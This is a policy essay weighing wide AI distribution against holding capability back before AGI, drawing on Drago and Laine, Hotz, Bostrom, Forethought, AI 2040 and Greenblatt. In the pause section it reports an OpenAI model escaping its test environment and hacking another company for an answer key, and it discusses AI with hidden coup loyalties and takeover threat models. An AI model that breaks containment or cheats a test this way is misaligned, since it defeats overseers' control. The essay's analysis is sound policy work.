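Publishing the weights of a frontier model mainly gives people a capability some months before an open-weight developer would have provided it. Once others catch up, the advantage of having it early disappears, along with any income that depends on being the only seller and the tricks users learn for getting around one model's weaknesses.

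Nobody can recall an open model, so its capability remains available, and an old model can stay useful after better ones exist. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes prefers a small Qwen model for programming, because having to supervise it closely keeps them familiar with the code.

General skills in working with AI stay useful for longer than any one model. Someone who has learned to check AI's work, or a manager who has reorganised a team around AI, can apply most of what they learned to the next model. But these skills are valuable only while people still have a part in the work. Learning to supervise an AI programmer is worthwhile if that supervision is needed for ten years, but not if it is needed for only two.

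Hardware lasts for several years and can become more useful during that time as models improve. A gaming card that ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, with an ECI score of 136.8, could run Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B the following April, with a score of 145.0, so its owner gained 8 points without buying anything. The card still falls behind new chips, since the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Even so, a university given computing power benefits through several generations of models, compared with perhaps one if it is given a single model's weights.

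Control of AI can become more concentrated if an early leader keeps its customers after rivals match its models' performance. Pilz and colleagues describe how a leader can do this by building AI into products that people already use or by producing at a scale that lowers its costs. According to Interconnects, companies can also improve their models using feedback from real work. Selling access widely therefore spreads the use of AI while strengthening the seller. Open weights instead let other firms build businesses that don't depend on the developer's permission.

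Laws may fit the technology less well each year unless lawmakers update them. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 training operations by 2030, so a rule that uses that threshold to cover a few frontier models would come to cover many ordinary ones. The rule could also miss capable models from the start. Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of the threshold but matched a model that probably used five times the threshold.

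## The argument for wide distribution before AGI arrives

Many people who expect AGI within a few years want AI to spread as widely as possible before then. Their argument has five steps, though few proponents state all five.

1. AGI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. Any company, government or small group that has it alone will gain power that others cannot later take away.
3. Most people will lose their bargaining power once employers and governments no longer need their labour.
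4. From then on, people will share in AI's benefits only if those who control it choose to share them.
5. So AI has to be in many hands before AGI arrives.

Only the first step of the argument is about when AGI will arrive. If AGI were 40 years away, the dangers in the other steps would be just as serious, but there would be time to deal with them gradually.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base the argument on a comparison with oil. Some oil-rich states neglect their citizens because their money comes from oil rather than from taxing people's work. Drago and Laine think AGI will put governments and large companies everywhere in that position. Businesses now need skilled workers and states need taxpayers, so both have a reason to want schools and hospitals even if their leaders don't care about people's welfare, but that reason disappears once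 AI does the work.

Drago and Laine use the term "pyramid replacement" for how AI would replace a company's staff from the bottom up. Suppose an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, a fifth of the employee's cost or less. The firm first hires fewer graduates, which requires no layoffs. Later, a recession or a bad quarter gives it an excuse to dismiss its remaining juniors. Better systems then take over the managers' work, and a few firms might end up with no human staff, though Drago and Laine call this last stage the most speculative. Each cut makes sense for a firm whose competitors are making the same cut.

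Drago and Laine's remedy in *The Intelligence Curse* is to "avert, diffuse, democratize". Averting catastrophe comes first because a disaster would bring calls to lock AI down. They list five kinds of warning shot and expect two to make governments centralise AI: a major attack that someone clearly carried out with AI's help, and an attempt at mass killing by an AI itself. They would prevent these with defensive technology rather than by limiting who has AI.

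Drago and Laine divide diffusion into two phases. In the first, while people can still add something to AI's work, developers should build tools that need a person to direct them, and provide cheap open models, easy ways to fine-tune them on local knowledge, and affordable computing power. In the second, each person would have AI agents that follow that person's judgement and earn them an income. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

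The democratising part includes campaign finance reform, changes to anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. It also includes plans for a public fund that would own stakes in highly automated companies and pay citizens a dividend.

### How much time the programme has left

Drago and Laine believed in April 2025 that people had "at least a few years" before AI no longer needed their help. They based this partly on the trend in METR's time horizons, calculating that AI would take almost seven years to reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability and almost nine to reach a one-year horizon. Those figures fit a horizon that starts at about 15 minutes and doubles every seven months, if a month is 730 hours, including nights and weekends. Using a work month of 167 hours would have brought the one-month date forward by 15 months.

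The trend has since sped up. If the 80% horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from 15 minutes to about an hour by May 2026, when METR's longest was 3 hours 6 minutes. The table below restarts the calculation from that figure and from the roughly 12 minutes that Ramez Naam's figures imply for OpenAI's own research work. It assumes that 80% horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate METR found for its usual 50% measure.

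| 80% horizon | Drago and Laine, April 2025 | From METR's tasks, May 2026 | From OpenAI's own work, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (730 hours) | Around the start of 2032 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| One year (8,760 hours) | Early 2034 | Autumn 2029 | Summer 2031 |

"At least a few years" may still prove right if we count from April 2025, since autumn 2028 is three and a half years later. But by METR's measure, anyone who starts the programme now has less than two years until the first milestone, whereas Drago and Laine expected five. The milestones come later when measured on real work, where the horizon has also been growing more slowly than the table assumes. Neither milestone is AGI, so these dates show only how much the estimate has changed.

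Drago and Laine also expected AI to take longer over vague work that depends on context, and METR's November evaluations support them so far. Another of their reasons now looks weaker. They cited Epoch AI's argument that automating ordinary jobs would be worth more than automating AI research, so AI companies might spend their limited computing power on products that still need people. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that at least one leading company has sped up its research a great deal while also selling products.

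Some of the programme could still happen in two years. A legislature can ban AI systems from owning shares, and a developer can publish a model in a day. The programme also includes powerful chips in every home, new kinds of schools and brain-computer interfaces, which would take much longer. So would the gradual build-up of AI businesses owned by many different people, which was the main purpose of the extra years.

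### George Hotz and the slow takeoff

George Hotz, a programmer known for hacking the iPhone, made a more personal version of the argument in a 2023 debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Hotz compared humanity to a chicken farm, where the farmer rules because he is more intelligent, and feared becoming a chicken if only a trusted few could have powerful AI. He wanted an AI in his own room, on his side, that would protect him from other people's manipulation.

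In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, from the same year, Hotz argued that nobody can reliably reserve AI for good people, because the people who get power are usually bad. He said good people outnumber bad ones, so giving AI to everybody at least guarantees that most of its owners are good. "I'll always take anarchy over tyranny," he said. Hotz didn't think companies had a duty to publish their weights, and he accepted keeping them closed for commercial reasons, but he objected to companies keeping secrets in the name of safety.

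The argument that good owners of frontier AI would outnumber bad ones works only if each good owner can offset a bad one. If a single attacker can do harm that a thousand defenders can't prevent, a large majority of good owners isn't enough.

The AI in Hotz's room also protects him only if nobody else's AI is far ahead of it, so his case depends on a slow takeoff. He supported that assumption with a rough calculation in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023). He estimated the computing power of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops and that of all human brains at 160,000 zettaflops, which puts the machines about 16 doublings behind. He assumed one doubling every four years, so the machines would catch up in 64 years, around 2087.

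The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If the machines' computing power doubles every year, parity comes in about 2039. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year, so a four-year doubling time looks far too slow for the leading companies, though the world's computing power may not grow as fast as one company's spending. Parity with all of humanity is also the wrong threshold for Hotz's worry. A small group could dominate everyone else with far less computing power, since billions of people don't work together on one plan.

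*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* makes a simpler objection, accusing Hotz of reasoning that AGI must be many decades away because nobody knows when it will arrive. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that the two men never isolated what they disagreed about.

The debate with Leahy came closer to doing so. Hotz thought a new algorithm might give its discoverer a tenfold advantage but not a millionfold one, so publishing it would keep power in balance. Leahy answered that advantages multiply. If the discovery produced an AI that ran on one small computer and was as clever as a great mathematician, its owner could buy a thousand such computers and use them all to improve the algorithm. A tenfold improvement could become a ten-thousandfold lead before anyone else had started. Leahy also doubted that people would ever have superintelligent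 AIs working for them, because nobody yet knew how to make an AI care about its owner. He expected such systems to compete or cooperate with one another and ignore humans.

Hotz conceded in that debate that a weaker intelligence can never stand up to a stronger one, and that he could not build an AI that nobody could exploit. This seriously weakens his position because, if he is right, the AI in his room is little protection against a much stronger one in a company's data centre. To limit that gap, he proposed capping any organisation's share of the world's computing power, perhaps at 20%. He also told Fridman that he started his company, tiny corp, to keep computing power decentralised. Hotz's argument therefore supports spreading chips at least as strongly as it supports publishing models.

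Drago and Laine's argument also depends on takeoff speed. They argue that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over if everyone else also had capable AI, but only if the rogue AI couldn't improve itself extremely quickly. In a slow takeoff, wide distribution works fairly well as a defence, and a single holder's lead is also less dangerous. In a fast takeoff, the lead could be decisive, and everyone else's models would be too weak to help.

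### The same policy from a distant date

Others want AI spread widely because they think no sudden threshold is near. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They want policymakers to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and sums up the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

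Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level AI, and he expects progress towards it to be gradual. His main fear is that if people come to learn about the world mostly through AI assistants, a few companies that own the assistants could decide what everyone reads. Open models would let other countries and communities build assistants in their own languages and with their own values. They would also let outside researchers study the technology and start-ups compete with the large companies.

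On this view, openness poses little risk, because today's models are not powerful enough to be very dangerous and society will have time to adapt before much stronger ones arrive.

| | Timing | Main danger | What they want to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drago and Laine | AGI possible in the next few years | People lose their bargaining power | Tools that need people, open models, computing power, ownership |
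| Hotz | A slow, predictable rise | A few people with superintelligence dominate the rest | AI and computing power for each person |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Effects unfold over decades | Drastic restrictions that leave society brittle | The use of AI, and defences throughout society |
| LeCun | Not soon, and not from language models alone | A few companies control what people learn | Open models |

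People who disagree by decades about AGI can therefore support the same law. They even share a fear that governments will end up imposing drastic controls. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. They consider restricting access brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Drago and Laine likewise expect a catastrophe to bring in permanent controls.

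The two camps would react differently to new evidence about timelines, though. If Drago and Laine learned that AGI was 40 years off, they would no longer have a deadline for spreading AI widely, but they would still have every reason to want it spread. LeCun or Narayanan and Kapoor might still favour openness if they learned that AGI was two years off, but they would need a different argument, because they would have lost their reason for thinking that openness carries little risk.

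The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the slow timeline, particularly the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. At the end of 2025, workers used AI for only 5.7% of their tasks, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view quite well. But slow adoption by hospitals and law firms doesn't limit what an AI company can do with its own models. Anthropic, for example, used AI to speed up its research without having to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

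The downsides of openness also depend on what a model can do, regardless of when AGI arrives. Moonshot, whose business is open models, deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it. The company had evidently decided that full openness would have downsides, even though nobody was calling the model AGI.

### What a copy of the weights is worth

Publishing today's models does little directly to protect people after AGI arrives, because those models will probably be several generations old by 2029.

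A fresh supply of open models would help more, but even an up-to-date copy gives its owner far less power than the same model gives a large company. Suppose one copy needs a server with eight chips. A small business with one such server can run one copy, while a company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500. The company therefore has 12,500 times as much labour, which it can use to work on thousands of problems at once or try thousands of approaches to the same one. It can also use some of that labour to build a better model, which the small business can't do.

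The small business also pays more for each answer. *The Intelligence Curse* points out that large providers keep costs down by pooling many users' requests on the same chips. A server with only one owner sits idle much of the time. Drago and Laine hope that every home will eventually have a powerful chip. Until then, they suggest that people rent space in data centres with hardware that prevents the data centre's owner from seeing their data.

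The history of computers gives supporters of wide distribution hope, since personal computers turned a tool of large bureaucracies into one that almost anyone could use. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, doubts that AI is going the same way. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he writes that AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive and moving into ever larger data centres. The few who can afford them might capture all the economic value they create.

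Both descriptions are partly right. A model running on a gaming card can now match the frontier models of about a year earlier, so the models needed for any given capability do get smaller and cheaper. But frontier models keep getting more expensive, and power depends on how one's AI compares with everyone else's.

That comparison matters more for some tasks than others. Drago and Laine ask whether richer actors with stronger AI would crush those with weaker AI, and find no general answer. In financial trading, or a race to make a discovery, being slightly better can win everything. In other work, extra intelligence soon stops helping because progress is limited by missing information or a slow physical process. A hedge fund would lose money with last year's model, but a farmer using it might still manage a farm as well as anyone.

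Open models also help lower prices. Drago and Laine worry about a period when an AI that can replace a skilled worker costs around $20,000 a year. An employer would gladly pay that, but few individuals could. Competition from open models should shorten that period. That would benefit small firms and self-employed people, but only while their own labour still adds value.

### Bargaining power when nobody needs your labour

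The claim that people will lose their bargaining power is strongest in countries where they have little besides their labour. In a democracy, people also have votes. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. Drago and Laine accept part of this. They write that a stable, effective democracy can override the incentives of capital, so they want to strengthen democratic institutions first. They fear that those institutions will weaken once powerful people no longer gain anything from a healthy and educated public.

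Narayanan is less worried about labour, and predicts in the slides that in a world with advanced AI, "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." If people move into supervising AI and deciding what it should do, they will keep some bargaining power. This argument depends heavily on the timeline, because it holds only while AI still needs supervision.

Barak gives an example of what depending on goodwill might look like. In an essay on AI's benefits, Dario Amodei suggested, while admitting deep uncertainty, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the systems thought worth rewarding. Barak compares this to a parent deciding how to reward their children, and finds it close to a benevolent dictatorship. He writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence," and he counts the AI itself as a party.

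But a country could also protect people through law, without spreading AI in advance or relying on private goodwill. It could legislate now for a fund that takes a fixed share of AI companies' profits, or write a right to basic income into its constitution. People would then have a legal claim after AGI arrives, even if they had never owned a model. They would still depend on courts and officials to enforce that claim. Even so, this option weakens the last step of the argument, because people might need a binding promise before AGI arrives rather than the technology itself.

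Handing out ownership early can also fail. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid move to a market economy in the 1990s as a warning about sudden change, because a few oligarchs quickly took over much of the economy. This happened even though Russia had given almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply. If people were allowed to sell shares in AI companies, they could do the same during a wave of layoffs, so an income that nobody can sell might protect them better.

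### Everyone, or several accountable bodies

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, provides the most detailed support for the claim that a sole holder of AGI would gain lasting power. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to misuse such AI.

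Such AI would make coups easier in three ways. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same report, notes that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants. AI could replace those people, removing the chance that they refuse an order. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would pass security tests and then take part in a coup after the army had deployed them. Finally, a few senior officials could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

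Distribution most directly addresses the danger of exclusive access. Forethought's report recommends that developers share frontier AI with several independent stakeholders, but doesn't ask them to give it to everyone. It also recommends technical expertise in the executive and the legislature, and security measures that hold even against a company's own senior executives. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, because if one company supplied the army, the police and the courts, a hidden loyalty in its AI could affect all three.

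Having a few bodies hold the strongest AI might be enough to guard against a coup. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of every holder, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of cooperating. The chance that all of them cooperate is 1 in 100 with two holders and 1 in 100,000 with five. Adding a billion more holders would barely reduce the risk further, and many of them might misuse AI in other ways.

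The calculation fails if the holders aren't independent. Five agencies that answer to the same president are closer to one holder than to five, so it is important that a legislature, a court or a rival company also has access. The same problem affects Hotz's hope that thousands of competing AIs would keep one another in check. If most of those AIs are copies of one open model, they will share its weaknesses and any loyalty its developer hid in it.

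Having many holders of frontier AI does not necessarily create a balance of power. When Hotz argued that competing AIs would pull society in different directions and so prevent any one of them from winning, Leahy asked why adding more powerful fighters to an unstable world would make it more stable. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, written in 2026, supports that doubt by arguing that once hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos reach competitors and then open models, a smaller group will be able to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical political moment. This is less than a full coup, because causing disruption is easier than governing afterwards, but it means wide distribution makes one route to seizing power easier while making another harder.

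Sharing with several bodies also has a weakness, because they need the models the company itself uses. A legislature with access only to the public version could be months behind the company's staff, and that delay matters more the faster AI improves. The legislature would also need enough computing power to run the models at scale, and people who know how to use them.

Forethought's proposal also doesn't address the loss of bargaining power that worries Drago and Laine. A parliament, a supreme court and three companies could all have AGI and keep one another in check, yet still neglect people whose work they no longer need.

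## The argument for holding capability back as AGI approaches

People who expect AGI soon can also conclude that developers should share less of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early and careful version of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By "openness" he mainly meant promptly releasing source code into the public domain and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought almost any increase in openness would do good in the near term, but that openness about code and science could become dangerous shortly before superintelligent AI arrived.

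In the near term, giving away code and ideas spreads their benefits at almost no cost, because they don't run out when more people use them. A law that made every developer publish would slow research by reducing the profit from new ideas, but it would also speed research up by stopping companies from duplicating one another's work, and Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. A single developer that chose to publish more would probably speed up progress.

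Bostrom considered two long-term problems. The control problem is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who command such an AI to use it for the common good. Faster progress would leave less time to solve the control problem, but Bostrom expected openness to speed up progress only modestly. He worried more that openness would bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them reach the frontier at about the same time.

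### What a lead can buy

A developer with a clear lead can stop to finish its safety work, some of which may be possible only once the rest of the AI exists. Suppose this work takes four months. A leader six months ahead of its closest rival can do it and still be two months ahead. With a lead of only three months, it would fall a month behind, and the rival may go ahead without the safeguards. If the leader's own publications cut its lead from six months to three, then by publishing it lost the chance to finish the safety work while still ahead.

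Developers in a close race also risk falling behind if they use safeguards that make their AI less effective. In one of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a large lead could use the slow version without being overtaken.

Extra competitors make the problem worse. If each rival close behind the leader has an independent 20% chance of pressing on without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two rivals and 89% with ten. Adding holders reduces the risk of a coup that needs all of them to cooperate, but it raises the risk of an accident, which a single careless developer can cause.

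All this assumes that the leader wants to use its lead for safety rather than to get further ahead. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and four co-authors write that they don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone to reduce the risk. If they are right, keeping methods secret would protect a lead that nobody planned to use for safety.

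### Open about what, and until when

Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately. A developer can, for example, publish its safety research but keep its code private.

| What a developer could share | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Good while advanced AI is far off, dangerous near the end | Brings rivals closer together |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, unless they reveal too much else | Outsiders can add labour and catch mistakes |
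| What its AI can do and what it expects next | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush |

Outsiders may be especially useful for safety because people can fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, which are easier to test.

Whether to publish algorithms and code depends on the timeline. If advanced AI is decades away, other people will have learned or rediscovered today's methods long before the final stage, so publishing them now makes little difference. If it is two years away, today's publications could determine how closely matched the competitors are in that stage. A short timeline is therefore a reason to withhold algorithms and code, contrary to the argument that it makes sharing everything urgent.

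A developer could therefore start open and close later, as Sutskever proposed in 2016. Bostrom pointed out that a company free to stop publishing has not committed itself to sharing advanced AI, and that commitment was one of the main reasons for wanting openness. Moving from closed to open may also be easier than moving back, in which case a developer that starts open has less freedom to change course later.

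The American think tank IFP recommends a similar division today. It wants frontier companies to publish information about the automation of AI research and its risks, and government agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft.

### The call to pause or pace development

Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, and in November 2026 they called for companies to pause frontier development or at least slow it down substantially. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

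They give two reasons. The first is that companies are not on track to align a SAR, that is, to make sure it has the goals its developers intend. If a company used a misaligned SAR to build better AI, an untrustworthy system would shape all the later ones. The second is that China could probably steal the recipe for training a SAR, and maybe the weights.

The risk of theft is a reason to pause training rather than finish a model and keep it secret, because nobody can steal a model that no company has trained. If a rival steals the training recipe, the leader's advantage lasts only until the rival completes its own training run, and almost none remains if the rival steals the weights.

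80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* cites an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment as evidence that control is already slipping. The model used previously unknown security flaws to break out, then hacked another company in search of an answer key. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. The incident shows that a model will break rules for a test score and that OpenAI's containment failed. It is weaker evidence about whether future models will pursue long-term goals of their own, which is what Kokotajlo mainly fears.

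One objection is that rivals may not hold back. Many people inside the companies share this worry. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Sutskever and Amodei, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. Citing the competitive pressure on each company, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

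*Racing to Ruin*, a paper described by Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, presents an economic model in which two competing firms, as they advance their technology, raise the chance of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. The paper concludes that a stable slowdown depends on some transparency about each firm's technology and on each firm being able to see the other as trustworthy and rational.

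Bostrom cited an earlier model in which transparency about capabilities made the race more dangerous. Both results could hold in different circumstances. A company that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry if there is no agreement between them, but seeing the rival keep to an agreed limit gives it a reason to wait.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

Even companies that trust one another may not be legally free to agree to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google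 made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors that would make subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination began months earlier, and cite a July statement by senior employees that appears to be *Pacing the Frontier*. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

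Huamani notes that Amodei's essay had already acknowledged possible antitrust difficulties and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. If the plaintiffs win, companies that want to slow down together will probably need the government's help. The suit may discourage private talks even before a court rules.

A company can still pause without its rivals. Later in September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. But stopping to deal with an accident is easier to justify to investors than spending four months on the safety of a model that seems to work.

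Congress could instead pause advanced AI development nationwide. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to do this, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A national law would end the competitive pressure from American rivals but not from Chinese ones, which is why the AI Futures Project wants an international agreement.

### Who would hold advanced AI under *AI 2040*

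*AI 2040* describes what such an agreement could look like. Its central proposal, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan would distribute some parts of AI far more widely than companies do now and restrict access to others.

| Part of AI | Who would have it |
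|---|---|
| Algorithms, code and records of experiments | Nearly all of it open to the public |
| Use of frontier models | The public, with refusals and some monitoring |
| Computing power for AI research | Anyone who pays, inside monitored data centres |
| Weights of frontier models | Nobody outside secure data centres |
| Nearly all advanced AI chips | Data centres that the United States and China can both inspect |

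Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". This resembles the openness Bostrom warned against, since publishing algorithms would let dozens of companies catch up. But the leader needs a margin only if its rivals can keep advancing while it slows down, and an enforced agreement would slow everyone down together. Publishing the algorithms before reaching such an agreement would produce the close race Bostrom feared.

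Publication would also give companies less reason to race. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, gives the example of a model's written reasoning, which people can read to spot bad behaviour. A company might replace readable reasoning with something more efficient to get ahead of its competitors. If its competitors could all copy the new method at once, the company would lose the safety benefit and gain almost no advantage.

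It is difficult to keep the weights in while letting research out. The plan limits the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second and makes a public copy of everything that leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* claims that stealing the weights this way would take decades. A thief using the whole connection could take the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 65 days. A thief hiding the weights in 1% of the traffic would need about 18 years, or between four and five years for a copy compressed to a quarter of the size. So the limit helps a lot, but only if inspectors can stop anyone from using much of the connection for theft.

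The plan makes no serious attempt to keep algorithms secret. The supplement estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency. That would fall to 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site but could go home, and to 14% if they could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. The AI Futures Project accepts the highest leak rate because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

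### Secrecy and concentrated power

Without an agreement like this, holding AI back means leaving it with the companies that already have it. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) says three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI through programming interfaces. Its writer works for the AI company Reflection and favours open weights, but the concentration is also a problem for those who favour holding AI back. *AI 2040* warns that whoever wins the race could control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

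A lead of that length could be too short for safety work but long enough to seize power. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's default assumption that superintelligence follows only two months after AI that outperforms top experts. Two months is shorter than the safety delay in the example above, but it might be plenty of time for someone with a large AI workforce that nobody else can match to seize power.

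Secrecy also makes the public depend on the companies for information. A regulator who needs to know whether a new training method is safe can often ask only the company's own staff, who have an interest in the answer. Outsiders can't check whether a model has hidden loyalties either. Under Plan A, they could follow the records of how a company trained its model.

However, openness doesn't always keep power out of the hands of a small group. Bostrom illustrated this with a simple model that he admitted was unrealistic. If a researcher finds any given key idea at a rate r per year, the chance of finding it within y years is

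p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and the chance of finding all k ideas needed for advanced AI is p^k. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, a team of ten has a 65% chance. When the AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 276 times as likely to succeed. If other people have already published two of the three, it is only 6.5 times as likely.

Openness helps small groups more than large ones if the final obstacle to AGI is an idea, but it helps whoever has the most chips if the obstacle is computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, which suggests that chips matter more today, though an unexpectedly efficient algorithm could change that.

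Plan A has to overcome strong resistance. *Total research transparency would be nice* favours the idea but calls it a "very tall order", because it would destroy much of the value of the companies' intellectual property and require the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* acknowledges that a company that must publish every result may avoid research that could show its models misbehaving.

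A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that a government convinced of the danger would simply take over the AI companies. A single state would then control frontier AI, which is one of the outcomes the plan is supposed to prevent. Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make such a takeover more likely, because a government would know when to act. He expected openness about code to make it less likely, because there would be less to seize.

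The dates are also a problem, because the scenario's agreement comes in 2029 but the same group now expects a SAR in 2027. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. An agreement that had to take effect in early 2027 would need to start with a cruder measure, such as halting large training runs.

The group also doesn't want such a halt to last indefinitely. Treaties collapse, as New START did after tensions over Ukraine. The group thinks that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. But cheaper training would eventually make inspections ineffective too. If costs fall 3.6-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a $10 billion training run would cost under $30,000 after ten years. If a deal also slowed research, costs would still fall,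 but more slowly.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The risk of misuse is a more immediate reason to hold weights back. A company can block people who use its closed model to make weapons, but not people who have downloaded an open one. *AI 2040* recommends against publishing the weights of frontier models, partly because users can easily remove the safeguards and because a secret project could use the models to speed up its own research.

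More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have warned Washington in a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, citing the need to compete internationally. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* reports that James Landay, the institute's director, agrees with the instinct behind the letter but wants developers to open more than the weights.

One can also support halting frontier development while leaving open models alone. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open models, argues that current open models are not capable enough to begin improving themselves and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them that way. This is a reasonable argument about loss of control, but it doesn't cover the risk of a terrorist using an open model for help with a virus.

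Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh that danger against the benefits in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He estimated that open-weight models with this ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-protected closed models had it. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt estimated that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and he thought such open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take a larger increase or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19.

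At $1 million to $10 million per life, the harm comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. But he thought the total benefits probably outweighed the deaths, because open models could reduce the risk from much more powerful AI later. Safety researchers outside AI companies can retrain an open model and study its internal workings, and the public gets a better idea of what AI can do.

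This conclusion depends on how dangerous later AI is. Greenblatt gave a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, or about 1.6 billion. Reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of deaths from misuse. Someone who expects AI to kill 1% of people would need a reduction of about one part in 800. Greenblatt did not estimate how much open models reduce the risk and acknowledged that they could also increase it by helping outsiders build more capable AI.

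Greenblatt therefore didn't recommend releasing such models, and described doing so as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thought that people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against releasing them. He expected open weights to become harmful once models could make algorithmic progress perhaps 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the best closed models have already passed the first threshold. Open models with similar abilities could follow within months, so his 2025 reasoning may soon count against releasing the strongest ones.

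Greenblatt also thought some precautions were worthwhile whatever one concludes about open weights. Developers could remove virology data before training, which he guessed might halve the risk or cut it to a third, although a determined user could train the model on that data later. Companies that make DNA to order could check their customers and the sequences they request much more carefully. If AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models, there would be much less to gain from open ones.

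## Staged release and the time it buys for defence

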